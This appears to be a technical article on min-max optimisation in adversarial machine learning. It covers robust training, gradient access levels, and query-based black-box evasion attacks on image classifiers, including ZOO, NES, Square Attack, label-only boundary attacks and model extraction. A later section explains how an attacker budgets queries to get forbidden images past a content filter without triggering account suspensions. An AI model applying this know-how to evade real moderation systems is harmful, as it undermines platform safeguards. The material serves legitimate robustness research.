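# Min-max problems in adversarial machine learning when the attacker can only query the model

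## The game between attacker and defender, and who can compute which gradient

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Some attackers corrupt a model's training data, and others try to extract the training data or the model's weights. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found that they could use gradients to create them for neural networks.

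The defender wants the model's loss to be low, and the attacker wants it to be high. This makes the contest a min-max problem, in which the defender chooses $x$ to minimise the largest value that the loss $f(x, y)$ can take over the attacker's choices of $y$. Choosing $y$ is the inner problem, and choosing $x$ is the outer one. This notation leaves out what each side knows. The model's owner can compute exactly how the loss responds to any small change, while an outside attacker may see only the answers to its queries, or nothing at all.

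### Robust training as a formula

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's weights $\theta$, which training adjusts. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

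Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation the attacker adds to the input, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A common choice of $S$ lets each pixel change by at most some $\varepsilon$, on the reasoning that a person would hardly notice. The maximum is inside the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ (the average over the data), so the attacker can choose a different $\delta$ for each input after seeing it. If the loss under the worst $\delta$ is small on an example, no attack within $S$ works on that example, but the formula implies nothing about attacks outside $S$.

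The formula is also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player loses, the other gains. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) disputes this modelling choice, pointing out that algorithms built on it have not produced enough robustness.

### Two gradients of one loss

A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each adjustable number increases. A small step along the gradient raises the loss, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. The loss above has two relevant gradients, one for each thing that can be changed.

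The gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, is what training uses: hold the data fixed and move the weights against it. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, is what an attack uses: hold the weights fixed and move the input along it. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

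$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Mądry and colleagues train against a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the result back into the allowed set after each one.

Anyone who holds the weights can compute both gradients with backpropagation. A forward pass first runs the input through the network's layers and stores what each layer produces. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer, using each layer's weights and the stored values. This gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight and, if continued back to the input, with respect to the input as well. Someone who sees only the final output has neither the weights nor the stored values, so they cannot run backpropagation.

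A linear classifier with two features is small enough to do by hand. Let the weights be $w = (2, -1)$ and the input $x = (1, 1)$, with true label $+1$. The score is $w \cdot x = 2 - 1 = 1$, and the classifier predicts $+1$ whenever the score is positive, so it is right. Now let the attacker change each feature by at most 0.4. The first feature has a positive weight, so lowering it hurts. The second has a negative weight, so raising it hurts. The worst perturbation is $(-0.4, +0.4)$, which takes the input to $(0.6, 1.4)$ and the score to

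$$1 - 0.4 \times (|2| + |-1|) = 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.2$$

and the label flips. The other three ways of moving both features by 0.4 leave scores of 0.6, 1.4 and 2.2, all still correct. With two features an attacker could try all four corners, but with a thousand features there are $2^{1000}$ of them, and the input gradient picks out the right one immediately.

With the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the gradient with respect to the weights at the original input is about $-0.27 \times (1, 1)$, a multiple of the input. The gradient with respect to the input is about $-0.27 \times (2, -1)$, a multiple of the weights. So anyone who knows the direction of a linear model's input gradient also knows its weights up to scale.

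In the linear case, the inner problem also has a closed-form solution. The worst perturbation lowers the margin $y\, w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses this to turn the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation of $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x + \varepsilon \|w\|_1})$. No such formula exists for a deep network, so $\delta$ must be found by search.

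### What each kind of attacker can compute

Optimisation theory models an algorithm's access to a function as an oracle, which takes a point and returns information about the function there. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) defines a zeroth-order oracle as one that returns the value $f(x)$, and a first-order oracle as one that returns both the value and the gradient. The query complexity of a problem is the number of oracle calls an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. It does not count computation between calls, which suits the study of attacks, where the attacker's own computation may be cheap and each query may cost money or draw attention.

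The table divides levels of access in the way the literature usually does, for instance in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers.

| Party | What it gets from the target model | Exact weight gradient | Exact input gradient | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Everything | Yes | Yes | – |
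| White-box attacker | The weights | Yes, but it cannot change the deployed weights | Yes | – |
| Score-based attacker | Scores or probabilities, for all classes or the top few | No | No | Estimate the input gradient from differences between scores |
| Label-only attacker | The predicted class | No | No | Find where the label changes, and work along that boundary |
| No-query attacker | Nothing | No | No | Compute exact gradients of a substitute model and hope the attack carries over |

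A score-based attacker who knows the true label and receives probabilities for all classes can compute the cross-entropy loss from each answer. The attacker therefore has a zeroth-order oracle for the loss, but can vary only the input $x$, because the owner fixed the weights $\theta$ before the first query.

Suya and colleagues note that commercial interfaces tend to return confidence scores for only a few likely classes; Clarifai's models return at most 200. They found only one attack in the literature designed for that situation. When they built a better one and ran it with only the top score visible, a label-only attack that ignored the score mostly beat it. The rows are therefore ordered by how much information the attacker has, but existing attacks that use more information do not always perform better.

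A label-only attacker has a harder problem than the word "zeroth-order" suggests. The function it queries is flat nearly everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes, so two nearby inputs usually return the same value. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that label-only access is the realistic case for systems such as autonomous cars. Its attack handles the flatness by starting from a large perturbation that already fools the model and shrinking it while it stays adversarial.

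The no-query attacker may be someone writing malware to get past a filter they cannot test. Bose and colleagues define this attacker as one who knows a family of models to which the target belongs, has data similar to the target's training data, and can train a representative classifier from the family.

With the two-feature classifier, an attacker who sees raw scores can query $(1, 1)$, $(1.1, 1)$ and $(1, 1.1)$, get back 1, 1.2 and 0.9, and calculate the weights 2 and −1 exactly from the differences. A deep network is not linear, so the same calculation gives only an estimate that is good near the queried point. A label-only attacker who sends the same three inputs gets back $+1$ three times. A no-query attacker depends on its substitute. If the substitute has weights $(1, -1)$, their signs agree with the target's and the attack computed from them flips the real label. If it has weights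 $(1, 0.5)$, the attack is $(-0.4, -0.4)$, the real score falls only to 0.6, and the attack fails.

In NIST's usage, a "white-box" attacker knows more than the table assumes, including the training data and the settings of the training run. NIST also has a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. For gradients, the important distinction is whether the attacker has the weights.

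The search can be hard even with a gradient. Chewi states a classical lower bound for zeroth-order oracles: for functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube whose value changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any coordinate, every deterministic algorithm needs at least $\lfloor L/2\varepsilon \rfloor^d$ queries in the worst case to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 25 queries in two dimensions and nearly ten million in ten. Variants of the bound hold for first-order oracles, which also return gradients. Both kinds of oracle give local information, which helps only if the function is regular enough that its behavior near one point indicates its behavior elsewhere. The loss of a trained network near a real image seems to be regular in this sense. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several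 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. An attacker also rarely needs the maximum, because any $\delta$ that flips the label is enough.

### Who moves first

The attacker and defender can differ in their access to the model and in the order in which they move. These two differences are easy to confuse because a deployed attacker often has worse access but a more favorable place in the order.

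Take $f(x, y) = (x - y)^2$ with both numbers between 0 and 1. The first player chooses $x$ and wants $f$ small; the second chooses $y$ and wants it large. If $x$ comes first, the second player goes to whichever end of the interval is further away. The best $x$ is then the middle, and the result is $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$. If $y$ comes first, the first player copies it and the result is 0. In symbols,

$$\min_x \max_y\, (x-y)^2 = \tfrac14, \qquad \max_y \min_x\, (x-y)^2 = 0.$$

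Both players know $f$ completely and either could differentiate it. The whole gap comes from who gets to react.

A saddle point is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ at which neither player can improve its own result by changing its choice alone:

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Where one exists, the order of play doesn't affect the value. The function $f(x, y) = (x - y)^2$ has none, because the first player wants to close the distance whenever the two numbers differ, and the second wants to open it whenever they agree. Sion's minimax theorem guarantees that the order can be swapped when $f$ is convex in $x$ (curves upward) and concave in $y$ (curves downward), provided the sets of choices are convex and at least one of them is also closed and bounded. The theorem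 doesn't apply to this function because it is convex in both $x$ and $y$.

Randomising can make the order of play irrelevant. Suppose the second player commits to tossing a fair coin between 0 and 1, and the first must choose before the coin lands. The first player's best choice is then 1/2, and the expected result is 1/4 again, even though the second player announced its strategy first. Bose and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers. They let the attacker choose a distribution over adversarial examples and prove that the min and the max can then be swapped if, among other conditions, the family of classifiers is convex. Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not meet that condition.

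*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) describes robust training as a sequential game in which the first player picks a classifier and the second, having seen it, picks the noise. A solution is then an $x$ that minimises the worst case, together with a $y$ that attains it. Such a pair exists whenever $f$ is continuous and the sets of allowed $x$ and $y$ are closed and bounded, whether or not there is a saddle point. Mądry and colleagues call their formula a saddle point problem, as is common, but nothing guarantees that a deep network's loss has a saddle point. Data poisoning reverses the order, because the attacker corrupts the training set before the owner trains on it. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) therefore writes it as a max over perturbations of a min over weights.

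The order of moves does not depend on how much the attacker knows. An attacker moves second against a deployed classifier, even if it sees only labels. Poisoning happens before training, so a poisoner moves first even if it knows every detail of the training algorithm.

### Danskin's theorem

Minimising the worst-case loss by gradient steps requires the gradient of a maximum, and the maximising $\delta$ changes with $\theta$. Danskin's theorem states that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary weight gradient taken with $\delta$ held fixed at the worst perturbation for the current weights, so the defender does not need to track how $\delta$ changes.

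In the linear example, the worst perturbation gives the input $(0.6, 1.4)$ and a loss of about 0.80. The weight gradient at that input is about $(-0.33, -0.77)$. A step of half its size in the opposite direction gives the weights $(2.165, -0.615)$. With these weights, the score of the unperturbed input is 1.55 and the worst perturbation lowers it by 1.11, which is not enough to change the prediction. The worst-case loss falls to about 0.50.

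The conditions are that the allowed set is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in the weights with a gradient jointly continuous in the weights and perturbation, and that the worst perturbation is unique. Razaviyayn and colleagues guarantee uniqueness by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which gives it a single peak. Deep networks don't guarantee a unique worst perturbation, and their common components make the loss non-differentiable at some points.

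The theorem still holds in a weaker form when several perturbations tie for worst. The worst-case loss then changes in any given direction at the largest of the rates for the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues showed that moving the weights along the loss gradient at one of these perturbations raises the worst-case loss, and mistakenly concluded that moving the opposite way lowers it. That inference is valid for a smooth function but not at a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

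A two-weight case shows how this can happen. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the loss gradient is $(1, 2)$ under one and $(1, -2)$ under the other. A small step $-t(1, 2)$ lowers the first loss by $5t$ but raises the second by $3t$, so the larger of the two goes up. A step $-t(1, 0)$, against the average of the two gradients, lowers both by $t$. Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy based on this principle, which collects several adversarial examples and looks for the best combination of their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains the flaw by noting that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others.

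It is unclear how much this matters in practice. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the corrected method gained robustness faster early in training. But Latorre and colleagues report that plain PGD training still performs better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and that current theory cannot explain why.

A second gap is that the theorem requires a true maximiser, while PGD finds a local one. Razaviyayn and colleagues report that if the inner search always gets within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, the outer steps reach an approximately stationary point, with an accuracy that depends on $\epsilon$. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which a wrong inner point yields a gradient of zero, which stops training. Mądry and colleagues defend PGD on the more modest ground that if it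 has found a real adversarial example, a step against the gradient there lowers the loss on that example.

### The deployed game and the computation at home

During robust training, the model's owner plays both attacker and defender. For each batch of data, the owner's program uses exact input gradients to search for a perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss under the current weights, then adjusts the weights. This simulated attacker has white-box access because the weights are in the same computer's memory. After release, the weights are fixed, and a real attacker works with whatever access it has. The owner's use of exact gradients for both variables is therefore no evidence about what access a real attacker will have. Whether the owner should prepare for a white-box attacker anyway is a security question.

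The defender's training loop can also fail in ways that the deployed game does not. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a loop in which each side in turn plays its best response to the other's last move. The paper proves that this loop may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although a unique, robust equilibrium exists in its setting.

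Attackers run such computations too. In the no-query setting of Bose and colleagues, the attacker trains a generator of adversarial examples against its own representative classifier. It has exact gradients for both, but no access to the model it wants to fool. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who wants one perturbation to work against several hidden classifiers. The attacker minimises over the perturbation, estimating the gradient from queries. It also maximises over a second variable, which shifts weight to whichever classifier is hardest to fool, and it can compute that gradient exactly. The attacker controls both variables, and the problem includes no defender.

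## What an attacker can learn from queries

An attacker who estimates gradients from queries needs several of them for each step of the attack, and more for larger inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the loss at an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, which for an image are the colour values of its pixels. A score-based attacker can measure the slope of $f$ in any direction by moving $x$ a short distance in that direction and dividing the change in $f$ by the distance. The attacker has to choose which directions to measure and how far to move.

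### Gradient estimates and their errors

The most direct method changes one coordinate at a time. Let $e_i$ be the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, $g_i$ the true slope along that coordinate, and $\mu$ the length of the step, or smoothing width. The forward difference is

$$\frac{f(x+\mu e_i)-f(x)}{\mu} = g_i + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} + \dots$$

Everything after $g_i$ is bias, an error that remains however often the attacker repeats the measurement. The symmetric difference steps both ways from $x$, which cancels the second-derivative term:

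$$\frac{f(x+\mu e_i)-f(x-\mu e_i)}{2\mu} = g_i + \frac{\mu^2}{6}\,\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^3} + \dots$$

The slope of $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$ is 3. With a step of 0.1, the forward difference gives 3.31 and the symmetric difference gives 3.01. With a step of 0.01, they give 3.0301 and 3.0001.

Because services round their answers, too small a step can increase the error. If each value of $f$ may be off by $\eta$, rounding can add up to $2\eta/\mu$ to the error of the forward difference. If the second derivative is at most $L$, the total error is at most $L\mu/2 + 2\eta/\mu$, and this bound is smallest at $\mu = 2\sqrt{\eta/L}$. With $L = 1$ and answers rounded to three decimals ($\eta = 0.0005$), the best step is about 0.045 and the error is at most 0.045. With a step of 0.0001, the error could reach 10. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) reports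 this trade-off in experiments with noisy values, where most of the error came from noise at small $\mu$ and from bias at large $\mu$.

Estimating a full gradient takes $d+1$ queries with forward differences, which all share the value $f(x)$, and $2d$ with symmetric differences. Many of the papers below attack Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its inputs have 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 268,203 coordinates. One symmetric gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO*, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

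The alternative is to step in a random direction $u$ that changes every coordinate at once, and to use

$$\hat g = \frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

For small $\mu$ the fraction is close to the slope $g \cdot u$, so $\hat g$ is close to $(g \cdot u)\,u$. If the coordinates of $u$ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and mean square 1, the average of $(g \cdot u)\,u$ over all directions is exactly $g$. Suppose the gradient is $(2, -1)$, as for the score of the two-feature classifier earlier, and each coordinate of $u$ is 1 or −1. The direction $(1, 1)$ has slope 1 and gives the estimate $(1, 1)$. The direction $(1, -1)$ has slope 3 and gives $(3, -3)$. The two opposite directions give the same two estimates, so the average over all four directions is the gradient $(2, -1)$, although neither estimate is close to it.

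*A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that when $\mu$ is not negligible, the average estimate is the gradient of a blurred version of $f$. For $u$ with independent Gaussian coordinates, *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) bounds the resulting bias by $\tfrac{\mu}{2} L (d+3)^{3/2}$, where $L$ now limits how fast the whole gradient can change. The bound depends on the dimension $d$ because such a $u$ has length about $\sqrt{d}$, which makes the step much longer than $\mu$. An attacker who gets exact answers can compensate by shrinking $\mu$.

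Shrinking $\mu$ does nothing about the variance. Draw $u$ uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, so that its squared length is always $d$. The average squared length of the estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(g\cdot u)\,u\|^2 = d\;\mathbb{E}\,(g\cdot u)^2 = d\,\|g\|^2.$$

Subtracting the squared length of its mean leaves a variance of $(d-1)\|g\|^2$, and averaging over $q$ independent directions divides that by $q$:

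$$\text{variance} = \frac{d-1}{q}\,\|g\|^2.$$

Some papers, such as *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018), draw $u$ from the unit sphere and multiply the estimate by $d$, which is equivalent after rescaling $\mu$. The factor $d$ arises because the method samples all directions equally, and nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the gradient.

With $q = d$ random directions, the noise is still about as large as the gradient, whereas coordinate-wise differences give a nearly exact answer for the same number of queries. Random directions are therefore worthwhile only if the attacker uses far fewer than $d$ of them. In high dimensions, a small number of random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the estimate points roughly along the projection of $g$ onto the space they span, and the cosine of its angle to $g$ is about $\sqrt{q/d}$.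 For Inception-v3 and 50 directions, the cosine is 0.014, so a short step along the estimate raises the loss by about 1.4% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But 50 symmetric differences take only 100 queries, and the full gradient takes more than 5,000 times as many. Over successive steps, the components along the gradient add up, while the random components partly cancel.

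Attacks can also work with crude gradients. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave the single-step sign attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of coordinates and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of all signs were right. The attack changed each pixel value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

### From millions of queries to a few hundred

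Chen and colleagues built ZOO from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change to an input that produces the wrong label. They estimated gradients with symmetric differences instead of backpropagation, and used the logarithms of the network's output probabilities instead of its internal scores. The logarithm matters because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, so the raw probabilities of the other classes hardly change as the input changes.

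At each step, ZOO picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those, rather than computing a full gradient. It also searches for noise at a lower resolution, at first 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarges the result to full size, which initially cuts the number of coordinates from 268,203 to 3,072. On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO made the model choose a wrong label in 88.9% of cases within 1,500 steps. That is 384,000 queries, fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient with symmetric differences. The white-box attack it adapts succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large.

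A targeted attack, which makes a classifier output one particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted one. Chen and colleagues chose a photograph of a bagel that had resisted an untargeted attack and tried to get it classified as a "grand piano". They enlarged the noise grid in stages and concentrated on regions where the noise had already grown. The attack first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it did not succeed within the 20,000 steps allowed.

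Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) switched to random directions in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws Gaussian directions $u$, queries the model at both $x + \mu u$ and $x - \mu u$, and takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of the averaged gradient estimate. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 took a median of 11,550 queries. When the service returns only the top class and its score, the attack starts from a photograph of the target class and moves towards the original image in stages, keeping the target class on top throughout. The median rose to 49,624 queries in this setting.

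*Prior Convictions* contains a proof that NES is close to the best possible estimator when the gradient could be any vector. The gradients in an attack are more predictable than that. Successive gradients along an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tended to have similar slopes. *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives a simple way to see what such knowledge is worth. If the attacker has a guess $m$ of the gradient, it can estimate only the difference $g - m$ from queries and then add $m$ back. The variance falls to

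$$\frac{d-1}{q}\,\|g-m\|^2.$$

If the guess $m$ has a cosine of 0.9 with the gradient $g$ and the best possible length, then $\|g-m\|^2 = 0.19\,\|g\|^2$, so the attacker needs about a fifth as many directions for the same accuracy. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the attacker has only an estimate of the previous gradient. Ilyas and colleagues built an attack on these regularities using bandit optimisation, a family of methods that learn from the outcomes of the options they try. The attack keeps a guess of the gradient from step to step, corrects it with new queries, and treats the pixels within each block of neighbours alike.

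*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches at random instead of estimating gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that raise or lower each colour value by the full allowed amount $\varepsilon$. It then picks a random square, gives the noise there a new random sign in each colour channel, and queries the model once with the result. If the loss moves in the attacker's favour, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries another square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

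The attack works because of two features of the problem. Successful perturbations under a per-pixel limit mostly lie at corners of the allowed set, as the worst perturbation of a linear model does, so the attack searches only corners. Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, also respond strongly to square patches of constant colour. On the network ResNet-50, the attack averaged 73 queries, compared with 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of randomly scattered values, with independent signs. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the initial stripes were usually enough.

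The table compares attacks on Inception-v3. ZOO minimises total distortion, while the others may change each value by at most 0.05. The averages include only successful attacks, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker sees | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Any wrong label | All probabilities | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES | Chosen label | All probabilities | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
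| NES, adapted | Chosen label | Top class and its score | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
| NES, adapted | Chosen label | Top class | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| NES | Any wrong label | Loss | Average 1,735 | 77.8% |
| Bandits with both priors | Any wrong label | Loss | Average 1,117 | 95.4% |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | All probabilities | Average 197 | 99.7% |

The averages understate the progress because a better attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES.

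An attack that doesn't use gradients can beat one that does. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel, but they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 2.5 rather than the change to each pixel. PGD with exact gradients and 100 random restarts left the model with 36.0% accuracy, and the Square Attack left it with 2.4%. The cause is gradient masking, where the local slope of the loss near an input is a poor guide to where the loss is higher. The Square Attack uses random search, so it can jump past such places.

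### Attacks that see only labels

A label-only attacker cannot measure gradients directly, because small changes to an image rarely change the label. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the model still returned the target label. This share changes gradually as the image moves away from the boundary, so the attacker can use it in place of a score. The median in the table reached 2.7 million queries because each value of this substitute score takes many queries, and each gradient estimate takes many such values.

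More efficient attacks work at the boundary itself. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, describe the common design. The attacker first finds an image with the wrong label and then uses binary search on the path between it and the original to locate a point where the label changes. It sends slightly perturbed copies of that point, $x + \delta u_i$, and records $\phi_i = 1$ if the label is wrong and $\phi_i = -1$ if it is still right. The average

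$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i\, u_i$$

points away from the region with the right label. The attacker uses this direction to choose a new path towards the original image, searches along it for a closer boundary point, and repeats.

If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, $\phi_i$ is the sign of $g \cdot u_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin by which the wrong label wins. For Gaussian directions, the average of $\mathrm{sign}(g \cdot u)\,u$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the unit vector along $g$. The labels therefore reveal the direction of the gradient but not its length, and the attacker needs only the direction. The variance of the estimate relative to the squared length of its mean is about $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\, d/n$, compared with $d/q$ for scores. So labels give nearly as good a direction as scores from the same number of random directions, if the attacker is already at the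 boundary. The searches needed to stay there take additional queries.

According to Salmani and colleagues, the first attack of this type needed more than 100,000 queries on large datasets, and later versions cut that by one to three orders of magnitude. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 attacks that rely only on substitute models, all published between 2017 and 2023. In that comparison, CISA was the best label-only attack and MCG was the best score-based attack. MCG also uses a substitute model, and attacks that combine queries with a substitute model needed the fewest queries and the smallest perturbations.

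### When some queries cost more than others

The number of queries measures an attack's cost fairly only if every query costs the same, which may be roughly true for a paid service. Ilyas and colleagues cite a Clarifai model that cost $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their median targeted attack would cost about $22 if the model returned full probabilities and about $6,500 if it returned only labels.

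When an attacker tries to get a forbidden image past a content filter, each query that the filter recognises may count as a violation, while a query that passes draws no attention. In an ordinary label-only attack, the filter recognises roughly half the queries, because binary search and sampling around a boundary point both split them evenly across the boundary. If a social network suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses one account for about every 20 posts.

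Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided almost all recognised queries but ignored how many unrecognised ones they made. Salmani and colleagues show that the unrecognised queries can require more accounts. One such attack made about a million of them for every hundred recognised queries. On a network that allows 2,400 posts a day, an attacker who opens a new account at each daily limit needs about 400 accounts for the million unrecognised queries and ten for the hundred recognised ones.

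One search method uses the ratio of query costs to choose each test point. Suppose a recognised query costs $c$ times as much as an unrecognised one. The search tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way along the remaining path, measured from the end that already passes the filter, whereas binary search tests the middle. With $c = 9$ and a boundary equally likely to lie anywhere on the path, the test costs 9 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, for an average of 1.8. A test in the middle costs 5 on average. The test nearer the passing end yields less information, about 0.47 bits against 1, but its cost per bit is lower, at 3.8 against 5. With $c = 1{,}000$, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much in the comparison published with the method.

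The attacker changes the gradient estimate in a similar way. It moves the centre of its random samples away from the boundary into the unrecognised region, so that fewer of them trigger the filter, and gives more weight to those that do. In some settings the combined method reduced costs or perturbation sizes by up to 40% compared with existing attacks. An attacker facing a monitored service therefore does better to plan for the filter's response, which the loss $f$ does not include.

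### Getting real gradients through queries

An estimated gradient is useful at one input and for one step. The attacker could instead use its queries to obtain a model it can differentiate, and then compute as many gradients as it likes.

An attacker can use queries to train a substitute for the target model. In the attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker sends a small set of inputs to the target, records the labels and trains its own network on them. It uses that network's gradients to create new inputs in directions where the substitute's predictions change quickly, then queries the target for their labels and trains again. After a few rounds, it runs a white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. The attacker needs to make the training queries only once, however many inputs it wants to attack.

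The attacker can compute the substitute's gradients exactly, but they differ from the target's. Chen and colleagues tested the method on two small datasets, starting from 150 images and giving the substitute the same architecture as the target. On CIFAR10, it made the target give any wrong label in at most 76.1% of cases and a label the attacker chose in at most 11.5%. ZOO, which estimates the target's own gradients, reached 100% and 97%. They considered a substitute for Inception-v3 impractical because of that model's size. An attacker who has a substitute can still use its gradient as the guess $m$ and correct it with queries.

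The other way is to recover the target's weights, which is called model extraction. This is easy for a linear model, as it was for the two-feature classifier. Let the score be $w \cdot x + b$, with $d$ weights. A query at the zero vector returns $b$, and a query at the unit vector $e_i$ returns $w_i + b$, so the attacker can recover all the weights and the offset $b$ with $d + 1$ queries. A forward-difference estimate of the gradient at zero, with step size 1, uses the same queries.

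Tramèr and colleagues used this idea in 2016 against commercial prediction services. If the service returns a probability $p$ from a logistic model, the attacker first converts it back to a score with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

and then solves the same $d + 1$ equations. With several classes, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is again linear in $x$, so $d + 1$ queries still suffice for all the differences between classes. Rounded probabilities give approximate weights. A label-only attacker can find points on the boundary by binary search instead, and $d$ of them in general position fix the boundary, though not the scale of the scores.

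Deep networks are harder to extract because their gradient changes with the input. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, is linear within each of many small regions. At the border between two regions, some unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. For a unit in the first layer, the jump is a multiple of that unit's input weights. Extraction methods published since 2020 find these borders and use them to recover the network layer by layer. These methods have worked on small networks, and later ones need only the model's labels. In 2024, researchers recovered the last layer of some commercial language models, up to a linear change of coordinates, but not the layers beneath it. Full extraction would give an outside attacker the same gradients as the owner.

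### How many queries an attack must take

Lower bounds limit how far an attacker can reduce the number of queries, though their assumptions only partly match a real attack. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studies convex problems in $d$ dimensions where each round draws a random sample and the algorithm receives the function's value for that sample at two points it chooses. After $k$ rounds, the error can shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$ if the algorithm receives the full gradient for each sample, but only like $\sqrt{d/k}$ if it receives two values, so the same accuracy takes about $d$ times as many rounds. A simple random-direction method reaches this limit. With $m$ values per round, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/(mk)}$, and the disadvantage disappears as $m$ approaches $d$.

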